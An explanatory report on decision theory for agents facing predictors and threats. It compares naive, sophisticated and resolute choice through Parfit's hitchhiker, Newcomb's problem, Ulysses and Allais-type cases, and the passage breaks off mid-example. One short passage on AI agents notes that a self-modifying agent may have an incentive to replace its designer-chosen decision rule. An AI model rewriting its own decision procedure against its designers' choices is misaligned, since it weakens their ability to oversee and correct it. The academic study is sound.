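# Resolute and sophisticated choice for AI agents that face predictors and threats

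## Predictors, threats and three ways to choose over time

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that weighs options and acts on one of them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of the theory concerns single choices, but the part called dynamic choice concerns agents who choose more than once. Its typical problem is that a series of choices can serve an agent badly even though each one looked well suited to the agent's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to save for a decent retirement but spends each contribution, when it falls due, on one last indulgence.

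The saver's trouble comes from within, but an agent with perfectly steady aims can run into similar trouble when predictors act now on what they expect it to do later. A predictor is anyone who forecasts an agent's choice better than chance and acts on the forecast. A lender, for example, judges today whether the borrower will repay next year. Predictions also matter for threats. A threat is an announcement that one will harm the target, usually at some loss to oneself, unless it complies. Someone considering a threat has less reason to make it if the target will predictably refuse. Against predictors, an agent that decides each step on its merits can end up with less than an agent that holds to a plan.

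Decision theorists disagree on how a rational agent should respond to this. In sophisticated choice, the agent foresees its own later choices and plans around them. In resolute choice, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start, even where a fresh choice would depart from it. Both contrast with naive choice, in which the agent adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will later carry it out.

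### Expected utility, decision trees and policies

Most of the dispute takes place within expected utility theory. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability, and the theory's rule is to pick an option for which that average is highest. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, illustrates the rule with a patient who has one of two illnesses and is 40% confident that it is the first. Medicine 1 gives a utility of 9 against illness 1 and 3 against illness 2; medicine 2 gives 0 and 10. The sums are:

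- Medicine 1: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4
- Medicine 2: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

So the patient should take medicine 2.

If a test reveals the illness before the patient chooses, the problem becomes sequential. Theorists draw such problems as decision trees, in which time runs from the root outwards. At each branching point, or node, either the agent chooses, or chance or another party determines what happens. Every path ends in an outcome. A policy, or plan, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, formally defines a decision problem as the agent's current degrees of belief, its utilities and the acts open to it. A tree assigns one such problem to each node, and what Meacham calls a comprehensive strategy is a function that picks one available act for every decision problem.

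With the test, the patient has four policies. Always taking medicine 1 is still worth 5.4, and always taking medicine 2 is still worth 6. Matching the medicine to the result is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6, and taking the wrong medicine for each result is worth 1.8. These values use the patient's prior beliefs, the 40% and 60% held before the result comes in. After seeing the result, the patient updates by replacing the prior probability of each illness with its probability given the result. An *ex ante* judgement is made before the agent learns which situation it is in, and an *ex post* judgement is made afterwards.

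In this example the two points of view agree. Ex ante, the best policy is to match the medicine to the result. Ex post, a patient who learns that it is illness 1 compares 9 with 0 and takes medicine 1, and one who learns that it is illness 2 compares 10 with 3 and takes medicine 2. A patient who forgot the policy and chose afresh would therefore still do what it prescribes.

Agreement of this kind fails if the agent's wants change along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a tree to set out the standard example, in which Ulysses approaches the island of the Sirens. He can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation. Or he can sail unrestrained and choose, once he hears the song, between staying on the island for good and continuing home with his dignity intact. Before he reaches the island, he would most like to sail unrestrained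 and continue home. A naive Ulysses treats every path through the tree as open, so he sails unrestrained and never leaves the island. A sophisticated Ulysses plans backwards from what he will want when he hears the song. He rules out the path on which he sails freely home, and has himself tied up.

Ulysses has himself tied to the mast as a precommitment, an act that removes or penalises one's own later options. Defenders of resolute choice do not usually claim that he could do without it, since the Sirens' song changes what he wants. Their position matters when the agent's wants do not change.

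### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes such a case. He imagines his car breaking down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell too, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that he cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep the promise, even though making that decision would benefit him, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

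Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the story numbers. The agent is dying in the desert, and death would cost it the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will take $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Let dollars stand for units of utility, and read the 99% as the chance that she correctly forecasts what the agent will do in the city. Judged ex ante, the two policies compare as follows:

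- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

The policy of paying is better by 979,010, and it remains better when the driver is much less accurate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a driver who leaves a refuser behind only 70% of the time, which makes refusing worth −700,000. If she is right equally often about payers, paying is worth −300,700. With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever her accuracy is above about 50.03%.

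Once the agent arrives in the city, it knows that the driver rescued it. Paying would cost $1,000, and nothing the agent does can put it back in the desert, so ex post it does better to keep the money. The agent's preferences have not changed and it has updated its beliefs properly, but the best policy no longer matches the best act. Unlike the patient's illness, which did not depend on how the patient would respond to the test, the driver's decision depends on how the agent will act in the city, because she forecasts it.

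A naive chooser adopts "ride, then pay" because it is the plan worth most. In the city, it would choose again and keep the money. An accurate driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. A driver who could detect only insincerity would give it the ride, because it sincerely intends to pay when it promises. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this complication by supposing that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do on arrival, so that a false promise is equivalent to a false prediction of their own conduct.

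A sophisticated chooser starts from the last node, works out that it would keep the money, and concludes that it cannot follow the plan "ride, then pay". Its best remaining plan is to accept a ride if one is offered and pay nothing. It cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it behind too. A resolute chooser adopts "ride, then pay" and pays in the city, even though it would then be $1,000 better off walking away.

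| Chooser | Plan at the start | Act in the city | Driver's usual response | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ride, then pay | Keeps the money | Leaves it behind | −990,000 |
| Sophisticated | Ride, then keep the money | Keeps the money | Leaves it behind | −990,000 |
| Resolute | Ride, then pay | Pays | Gives it the ride | −10,990 |

The sophisticated chooser would do as well as the resolute one if it had an external means of binding itself, like Ulysses' mast. A contract with a penalty above $1,000 for non-payment would be enough, and at these stakes the agent should be willing to give up anything less than 979,010 to get one. Meacham distinguishes two things people mean by an agent binding itself. In the first, the agent has an additional option, an act that leads straight to the outcome its plan would have had. In the second, it has no additional options but has enough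 willpower to always carry out its plans. Sophisticated choosers can use the first kind of binding whenever it is available. Resoluteness is the second kind, and whether a rational agent can have it is contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the puzzle is what it could even mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If an agent cares about keeping its word, its utilities should include that concern, but then it simply prefers to pay when it reaches the city, and no special theory of resoluteness is needed. The hitchhiker case therefore tests resolute choice only if the agent would, all things considered, rather have the $1,000.

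Updateless choice goes further than resolute choice. The agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs, even if it never adopted that policy.

### Newcomb's problem

The literature also relies on an older case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The contents can no longer change. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

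Two arguments reach opposite conclusions, and a different decision theory supports each. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it. Someone who takes one box has a 99% chance of finding it full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.

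Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. Taking the second box cannot change what is in the opaque one. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both whatever *p* is. This is an argument from dominance, meaning that one option is better than the other whether the opaque box is full or empty.

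In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), where *U* is utility and *A* is the act, an evidential agent maximises E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among cases in which the act is *a*. A causal agent maximises E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if something outside the system set the act to *a*. The two quantities are usually equal, but they differ when something besides the act's effects links the act to the outcome, as the forecast does here.

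Evidential and causal theorists agree that evidential agents leave with more money, but disagree about what that proves. Evidential theorists ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Meacham reports that the usual reply is that a good predictor who pays people well for being irrational will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this reply consistent but not very satisfying. Sjölander sees no consensus after decades of debate.

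Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that philosophers should not dismiss the problem as science fiction, as some do. With these prizes, the evidential agent prefers one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, and Neal describes ways to exceed that accuracy today by exploiting statistical patterns in how people choose. In those settings, Neal thinks it rational to take both boxes. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that a chooser could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice causes the box to be full or empty, even a causal agent would then have reason to take one box.

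An evidential agent can still do badly with predictors, as the hitchhiker problem shows. In the city, evidential and causal agents both keep the money, because each already knows that the rescue has happened, and paying would be evidence only of a loss. The same happens in Newcomb's problem when the opaque box is made transparent. The predictor puts the million in that box only if she forecasts that the agent, seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, so it will almost always face an empty one. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is therefore separate from the dispute over plans, and either kind of agent can be naive, sophisticated or resolute.

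### Two senses of consistency

Writers on this subject often charge an agent with being "inconsistent over time", and the charge covers two different failings.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it never departs from a plan it has adopted. The naive hitchhiker is not, since it plans to pay and then does not. The resolute and sophisticated hitchhikers both are. The sophisticated one never adopts a plan that it foresees itself abandoning, so it plans to keep the money, and does so on the rare occasions when the driver misjudges it.

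An agent has self-endorsement if it would not change its own way of choosing even if it could. Suppose that, before the driver comes along, someone offers the sophisticated hitchhiker an operation that will turn it into an agent that pays. The hitchhiker expects −990,000 without the operation and −10,990 with it, so it accepts. It keeps every plan it makes, but it would still prefer to choose in a different way. Whether a sophisticated chooser lacks self-endorsement depends on the situations it expects to face. The patient with the two medicines, for example, has no reason to want such an operation.

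Philosophers disagree deeply about how much this counts against a way of choosing. Pettigrew argues that a correct theory of rational choice must recommend itself, since it cannot be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct. Standard expected utility theory passes this test, but many of its rivals fail. *Choosing How to Choose*, by Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, raises this objection to theories that allow for risk aversion. Parfit had reached the opposite view about the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. That theory's adherents should, if they can, make themselves into people who sometimes act against their own interest, but Parfit denies that this refutes the theory. The stranded man suffers because of his disposition, not because of anything the theory required him to do, and the theory implies that he should change that disposition.

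The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. In Pettigrew's test, the value of using a theory is the value of the options it selects, and the state of the world does not depend on which theory the agent uses. A mind-reading driver breaks that assumption, because she responds to what the agent would select before it selects anything. So the result that expected utility theory recommends itself does not carry over to a world with predictors. The principle behind the test might still hold there, though Parfit would dispute that.

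The term "dynamic consistency" is used in different ways in the literature. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls causal and evidential decision theory "dynamically inconsistent" because their followers refuse to make a payment that they would have seen the value of agreeing to beforehand. In this report's terms, that is a failure of self-endorsement. Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, uses "dynamic consistency" for the stricter principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if each of its steps is rational to carry out. The sophisticated hitchhiker violates that principle without ever breaking a plan. Schwarz does not think such violations are obviously a flaw, because an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like somebody else's.

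### Why the question arises for AI agents

Much of this is idealised for human beings, because people are hard to read and cannot pick their dispositions from a list. Software is easier to read, and its dispositions can be chosen.

The nearly perfect predictor in Neal's analysis must simulate a human mind, which is beyond present technology. But anyone who has a program's code, or a language model's trained parameters, can simulate it by running a copy on the situation in question. A deterministic program will give the same answer as its copy, and if the program draws on chance, repeated runs show how often it gives each answer. People without the code or parameters can still question a model and forecast from its replies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for instance, measures the similarity of two language models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions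 about Newcomb-like problems. Two random responders would agree about 34% of the time.

Designers can also choose an agent's decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a machine can follow the evidential rule as a procedure: it takes in beliefs and observations, computes the expected utility of each action, and performs the action with the highest. Other rules can also be written as procedures, some more easily than others. Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, the agent considers which output of its decision procedure would be best, given that predictors may be modelling that procedure. An agent that follows this theory pays the driver. Researchers who build learning agents have taken up the same cases. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem to argue that neither causal nor evidential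 agents accurately represent the causal structure of such an environment.

A designer chooses what kind of agent to build before the agent has met any driver or any box. This separates the question of which act is rational in the city from the question of which kind of agent it is best to send into the desert. The two are easy to confuse when the agent is a person. Someone could agree with Parfit that keeping the money is the rational act and still build a machine that pays the driver.

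However, the designer's choice may not last. An agent that can edit its own code, or that helps build its successor, is like the hitchhiker who is offered the operation. If the agent would not endorse its way of choosing when judging by that same method, it has an incentive to replace it. *Updateless Decision Theory* treats such self-modification as inherently risky.

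## The case for sophisticated choice

Defenders of sophisticated choice argue that an agent can now choose only its first step. It will choose its later steps when it reaches them, based on the beliefs and preferences it has then. So it should predict those choices, much as it would predict another person's, and pick its first step accordingly. On this view, a hitchhiker who would keep the money once in the city makes no mistake at any point, even though a driver who predicts this will leave the hitchhiker in the desert.

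### Backward induction

The agent finds the right first step by backward induction, solving the last choices in the tree first and working back to the root. The economist Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, draws the Ulysses story with more branches than usual. Ulysses can avoid the Sirens' island and get home late. If he sails near it, he can stop the crew's ears with wax or leave them open. If he stops them, he can either have the crew bind him to the mast so that he hears the song, or stop his own ears too. If he leaves them open, he will hear the song before he chooses between sailing on and staying on the island.

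Suppose that, before the voyage, Ulysses values the outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value before the voyage |
|---|---|
| Hears the song unbound and sails home | 10 |
| Hears the song at the mast and gets home | 9 |
| Gets home with his own ears stopped | 8 |
| Avoids the island and gets home late | 6 |
| Stays on the island and dies there | 0 |

He then works backwards:

1. If he hears the song unbound, he will want to stay. He now values staying at 0, so leaving the crew's ears open is worth 0.
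2. If he has used the wax, the mast is worth 9 and stopping his own ears is worth 8. He would choose the mast, so using the wax is worth 9.
3. Near the island he would therefore use the wax, and sailing near it is worth 9.
4. Avoiding the island is worth 6, so he sails near it.

Step 1 uses the preferences Ulysses will have on hearing the song to predict what he will do, and his present preferences to value the result. A naive Ulysses would value leaving the ears open at 10, because he would assume that he would sail on. The prediction does not have to be certain. If Ulysses gave himself a probability *q* of sailing on after hearing the song, leaving the ears open would be worth 10*q*, and he should do it only if *q* were above 0.9.

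Nobody can work backward from the end of a long decision tree. Hammond's example is chess, where neither people nor programs can follow every line of play to its result. Hammond proposes cutting such a tree short and estimating the value of the missing part at each cut. An agent can then work backward from those estimates, but the quality of the answer depends on their accuracy.

Game theorists use the same method. A strategy is a policy for one player, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point on. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames the players never reach. In a finite game whose players see all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria.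 Requiring an equilibrium in every subgame excludes some Nash equilibria, such as those that depend on a threat the player would not carry out.

Economists often treat a single person whose preferences shift as several players in such a game. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, discuss a consumer who, in period 1, values consumption over three periods at

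u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)].

Here u(x₁) is the utility of what the consumer has in period 1, δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β is an extra discount factor on everything that is not immediate. Let β be ½ and δ be 1, and let utility equal money. The consumer can take $100 in period 2 or wait for $150 in period 3. In period 1 these options are worth 50 and 75, so the consumer prefers to wait. In period 2 the $100 is immediate and worth 100, while the $150 is still worth 75, so the consumer takes the $100.

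Suppose the consumer can now lock the money away in period 1 until period 3, for a fee taken out of the $150. The period-1 player foresees that the period-2 player would otherwise take the $100, which is worth only 50 in period 1. Locking is worth half of what remains of the $150 after the fee, so the period-1 player will pay any fee below $50. For such a fee, in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the period-1 player locks the money, and the period-2 player would take the $100 if it were not locked.

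### Strotz on planning and paying to be bound

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the first formal treatment of this problem, with Ulysses' order to tie him fast as its epigraph. Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to spend over time and weights future consumption by how far off it is. The consumer later reconsiders the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proves that the consumer will always confirm the original plan only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each further unit of delay, making it *k* to the power *t* at delay *t*. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. The consumer with the $100 fails this condition, because in period 1 the consumer weights periods 2 and 3 equally, but in period 2 gives period 2 twice the weight of period 3.

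Strotz describes two rational responses. The agent can precommit, or can find the "best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz calls the second response consistent planning, and it is sophisticated choice without precommitment. Strotz thinks it irrational to carry on with the original plan merely because it was once the best, if it no longer is. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, reads Strotz as saying that nobody can implement such a plan without a precommitment device.

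Strotz found that many people pay to bind themselves. They put money into insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs that are hard to justify by their returns. Strotz took an academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, and gave up the interest. Strotz thought the fact to be explained was that people do not bind themselves more often, and suggested that they also value keeping their options open because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. A sophisticated chooser has to weigh the benefit of binding against the benefit of keeping options open. In the Ulysses example, being tied to the mast adds 1 to the value of the voyage if he could put wax in his own ears instead, and 3 if the only alternative is the detour. If he also feared that the ship might sink while he was tied up, he should subtract something for that risk.

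### Why an abandoned plan gives no reasons

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented a case that isolates the claim about options. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best thing the professor could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting somebody else review the book. A sophisticated chooser in his position declines. Nothing outside the professor stops him from accepting and then writing the review, but accepting today would not make him write it.

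Critics find this too lenient, since the professor uses his own future laziness as an excuse. Defenders can agree that he will deserve blame if he is lazy later, but this blame gives him no reason to accept today, because if he accepts, the review will never appear.

The professor's laziness and the Sirens' song both interfere with a good plan, but the hitchhiker's wants stay the same and the hitchhiker reasons correctly throughout. To show that "ride, then pay" is unavailable to a rational hitchhiker, defenders of sophisticated choice therefore need another reason why a rational agent would not pay. They appeal to separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on past plans or branches not taken.

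Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states the principle as a condition on decision trees. At any node, a rule for choosing must recommend the same acts whether the node is treated as part of the original tree or as the start of a new tree containing only that node and what follows it. Hammond considers this almost a tautology, because an agent that reaches the node faces only what lies ahead, and an earlier recommendation that differs "really carries no force". He makes one exception for an agent that cares about having made a resolution and about honouring it, in which case keeping or breaking the resolution belongs among the consequences.

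An example from the economist Mark Machina, which Wakker retells, shows why the exception matters. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but for fairness she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Suppose the coin favours Abigail. If the mother looks only ahead, she faces the same choice as before the toss and should again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat. On Hammond's approach, "Abigail wins the treat in a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different consequences, so the mother can hand over the treat without considering anything that no longer matters.

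Hammond acknowledges that the principle rules out no pattern of behaviour if anything at all may be added to the consequences. It has content only once someone has settled what counts as a consequence. That is settled in the hitchhiker case, because the agent would rather have the $1,000, all things considered.

### From separability to expected utility

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used separability to argue for expected utility theory itself. The crucial step is the independence axiom. Roughly, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles otherwise give C.

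Many people have preferences that conflict with this kind of principle. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, analyses the best-known ones, which the economist Maurice Allais described. A simple conflict arises for someone with the following two preferences:

- $1 million for certain over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million
- a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million

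The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of nothing mixed in, since 11% of 10/11 is 10%. So this person violates independence.

Now put the person in a tree. There is an 89% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise the person reaches a node and chooses between the certain million and the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Hammond has three premises, and they apply as follows:

- **Unrestricted domain.** A rule for choosing must cover every finite tree, including this one.
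- **Consistency.** At the node, the person must choose as in a fresh choice between the same two options, and so takes the certain million. Seen from the start, this behaviour amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees offer the same overall gambles, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same gambles in both. This tree offers an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. In a direct choice between those two, the person must therefore take the 11% chance of $1 million.

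But the person prefers the other gamble, so no rule that meets all three premises fits these preferences. Hammond shows that the premises force behaviour to follow a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence. They still allow some odd rankings, such as ranking gambles by the probability of the best outcome and considering the second-best only to break ties. A further premise, continuity, excludes this by forbidding an arbitrarily small change in the odds from making an acceptable choice unacceptable. An agent that meets all four premises must maximise expected utility.

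A sophisticated chooser need not accept all of this. The premise that the shape of the tree does not matter is additional to separability. Wakker reports that the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra keep sophisticated choice and accept that an agent's choices in a tree may differ from the plan it would have liked best at the start. Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen instead give up separability.

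Gustafsson shows that the first course can lead a person to pay for a gamble they could have had for free. Suppose that, before chance decides anything, the person can either pay $1,000 to receive the 10% chance of $5 million directly or enter the tree for free. A sophisticated chooser foresees taking the certain million at the node, so for them the free tree amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million. They will pay if they prefer the 10% chance of $5 million strongly enough. Yet the free tree offers that same 10% chance to anyone who would turn down the certain million at the node.

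Gustafsson blames the preferences for this waste. A defender of resolute choice can blame the method, since someone with the same preferences who stuck to a plan would have kept the $1,000. An expected utility maximiser never pays this kind of fee in trees like Hammond's, because its later choices always agree with its best plan at the start, and this supports Gustafsson's diagnosis. But each chance event in these trees has a fixed probability, so the result does not cover the hitchhiker, whose driver responds to a forecast of what the hitchhiker will do.

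### Levi and Seidenfeld

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld both defend sophisticated choice, but neither accepts all of Hammond's conclusion. Levi begins a reply to Hammond by distinguishing the extensive form of a problem from its normal form. In the extensive form, the agent chooses step by step through a tree, while in the normal form it chooses a complete strategy at once. Hammond's consequentialism requires both forms to give the same result, but Levi and Seidenfeld think the results can rationally differ. An agent that selects a complete strategy has no later choices to make, whereas an agent in a tree does and should take them into account.

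They also reject the requirement of a complete ranking. Levi allows an agent to hold several assignments of probability and utility at once, if its evidence and values do not single one out. An option is permissible if it is best on at least one of them. In 1988 Seidenfeld compared this with giving up independence. According to an *Editors Note* to the exchange, he argued that an agent without independence falls into a kind of incoherence in sequential choice that Levi's agent avoids.

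The test involves later nodes at which the agent rates its best options as exactly equal. For example, the certain million in the Allais tree can be replaced with a certain sum that the person finds exactly as good as a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At the node, it should not matter which of the two the person gets. At the start, though, these amount to an 11% chance of that sum and a 10% chance of $5 million, and someone who violates independence may strictly prefer one of them. The value of entering the tree then depends on a swap that the person will regard as irrelevant. Levi's agent can find two options permissible without rating them as equal, so it has no grounds for swapping one for the other. This argument also has critics, including McClennen, Hammond and Wlodek Rabinowicz, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

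A simpler doubt concerns completeness. Grilo (2026) summarised Hammond's theorems in plain language in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorems concern only how one can describe an agent's behaviour, and Grilo agreed. Hammond's rule must always select at least one acceptable option, and it may select two. The theorem treats two acceptable options as equally good, but an agent that could not compare them and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way. Hammond's argument thus gives an agent no reason to force a ranking where it has none. Backward induction does not require a ranking either, provided the agent can forecast which permissible option it will take.

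### Rationality at a single moment

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a more general view, time-slice rationality, that would explain why past plans have no authority. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how things ought to be at one time, from diachronic ones, which concern how they ought to be across time. Hedden holds that all fundamental requirements of rationality are synchronic. If he is right, an agent that drops a plan is not irrational just because its later choice does not match its earlier intention. It is irrational only if something is wrong with its attitudes at one of the two times.

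*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) applies this to agents who can foresee that their own desires will ruin them. Hedden takes an agent's options to be the decisions it can make now. A series of acts spread over time is never one of these options, so the fact that a different series would have gone better does not show that any single decision was irrational. Similarly, several people can each choose rationally and all end up worse off.

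Strotz had already compared one person over time to several people: "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals." He imagines brothers who share an estate. The oldest divides the income each year, and everyone knows that he will die within the year and the next oldest will take over. While in charge, he can set up an irrevocable trust or favour the brothers he likes best before they fall out of favour, but he cannot make his successor's decision.

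In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), Snedegar objects that rationality includes at least one diachronic norm, which requires people to fill in the details of partial plans. For example, someone might decide to spend June abroad but never choose a country. On any given day it may be reasonable to leave the choice until tomorrow, but by July something has gone wrong. Snedegar also explores whether synchronic norms could explain this. Even if they cannot, a norm that requires people to complete a plan does not require them to carry it out once they prefer to drop it, so the objection is a bigger problem for Hedden than for sophisticated choice.

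Sophisticated choosers can accept some norms that look diachronic. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that assumes sophisticated choice and arrives at a rule for revising beliefs over time as new evidence comes in. Skyrms considers an expected utility maximiser that reasons backwards but plans to revise its beliefs in a non-standard way, and shows that it will choose a sure loss in certain contrived decision trees.

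### Ropes and resolve

Sophisticated choosers will use anything that changes what they later do, including ropes, contracts, and resolutions they would be too ashamed to break. But defenders of sophisticated choice deny that having adopted a plan is by itself a reason for an agent to act against everything it prefers at the time.

Defenders of resolute choice must then explain what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may not regard the later node as a point where the agent is free to choose. In that case, the agent has already bound itself, and the decision tree should not show a choice at that node.

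A common objection is that sophisticated choosers must give something up to get what resolute choosers get for nothing. For example, a sophisticated hitchhiker would give up a great deal for an enforceable contract that a resolute one doesn't need. The reply is that this compares two different agents. An agent that will keep the money after the ride cannot choose to ride and then pay without a contract, because nothing it can do at the start leads to that outcome. It can only stay in the desert or ride with a contract. Similarly, a person who cannot swim makes no mistake by paying for a ferry, even though a swimmer could cross for free. He might wish he could swim, and take lessons if they were cheap, but he cannot get across today by deciding to swim.

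For Ulysses this reply seems right, since the song will determine what he does whatever theory of choice he accepts. It is less secure for the hitchhiker, an agent that keeps the money because it thinks only what can still happen matters. The free option is missing only because the agent accepts separability, so defenders of sophisticated choice cannot count its absence as further support for their view. They have to argue for separability directly, and their best argument is that once the agent is in the city, it has already had the ride and paying would get it nothing it wants.

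## The case for resolute choice

If separability holds, a rational agent never carries out a plan that it would reject in a fresh choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argues that a rational agent can give up separability. His argument is pragmatic. He judges a principle by how well agents who follow it do by their own preferences, and he finds that separability leaves them worse off.

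### McClennen's four conditions

McClennen breaks down Hammond's argument for expected utility into separate conditions on choice over time. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out four of them:

- Simple reduction covers problems in which the agent chooses once and chance does the rest. The agent must rank its plans exactly as it ranks the gambles they lead to, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.
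- Agreement of normal and extensive form requires the agent to accept the same plans whether it chooses step by step or leaves a whole plan to a machine.
- Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep to the plans it accepted at the start.
- Separability, as in Hammond's argument, requires the agent to treat the rest of the tree as a brand-new problem.

An expected utility maximiser with stable preferences meets all four in any tree whose chance events have fixed probabilities. Agents with other preferences may have to give one up.

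### The sequential Allais case

McClennen's example uses a variant of the Allais preferences, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Since 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100, the second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of nothing mixed in, so the agent violates independence.

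In the tree, the agent first decides whether to go on or take a side option. If it goes on, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a node where it chooses between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. The side option pays $2,401 with 34% probability and $1 otherwise, which is slightly better than a 34% chance of $2,400. McClennen assumes that the agent still prefers the 33% chance of $2,500 to the side option.

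| Chooser | At the start | On arrival at the node | Resulting gamble | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on, planning to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Takes the side option | Never arrives | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 | Agreement of the two forms |
| Resolute | Goes on, planning to gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 | Separability |

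The naive chooser does worst, because the side option would have given it the same odds and a dollar more in either case. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it would take the $2,400 on arrival, so it rejects a plan it would have accepted if a machine were carrying it out. The resolute chooser gets the gamble that all three liked best at the start. McClennen (1993) similarly argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that people who treat a social rule as no more than a maxim have to settle for a second-best outcome.

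A defender of sophisticated choice can reply that the side option is not a sure loss, since it pays $1 in cases where the resolute chooser gets nothing. An example in Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, is harder to answer. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so it would rather bet $100 on red than on black or yellow, even if those bets carry a small bonus. Let the bonus be $2, paid win or lose. The agent has two options:

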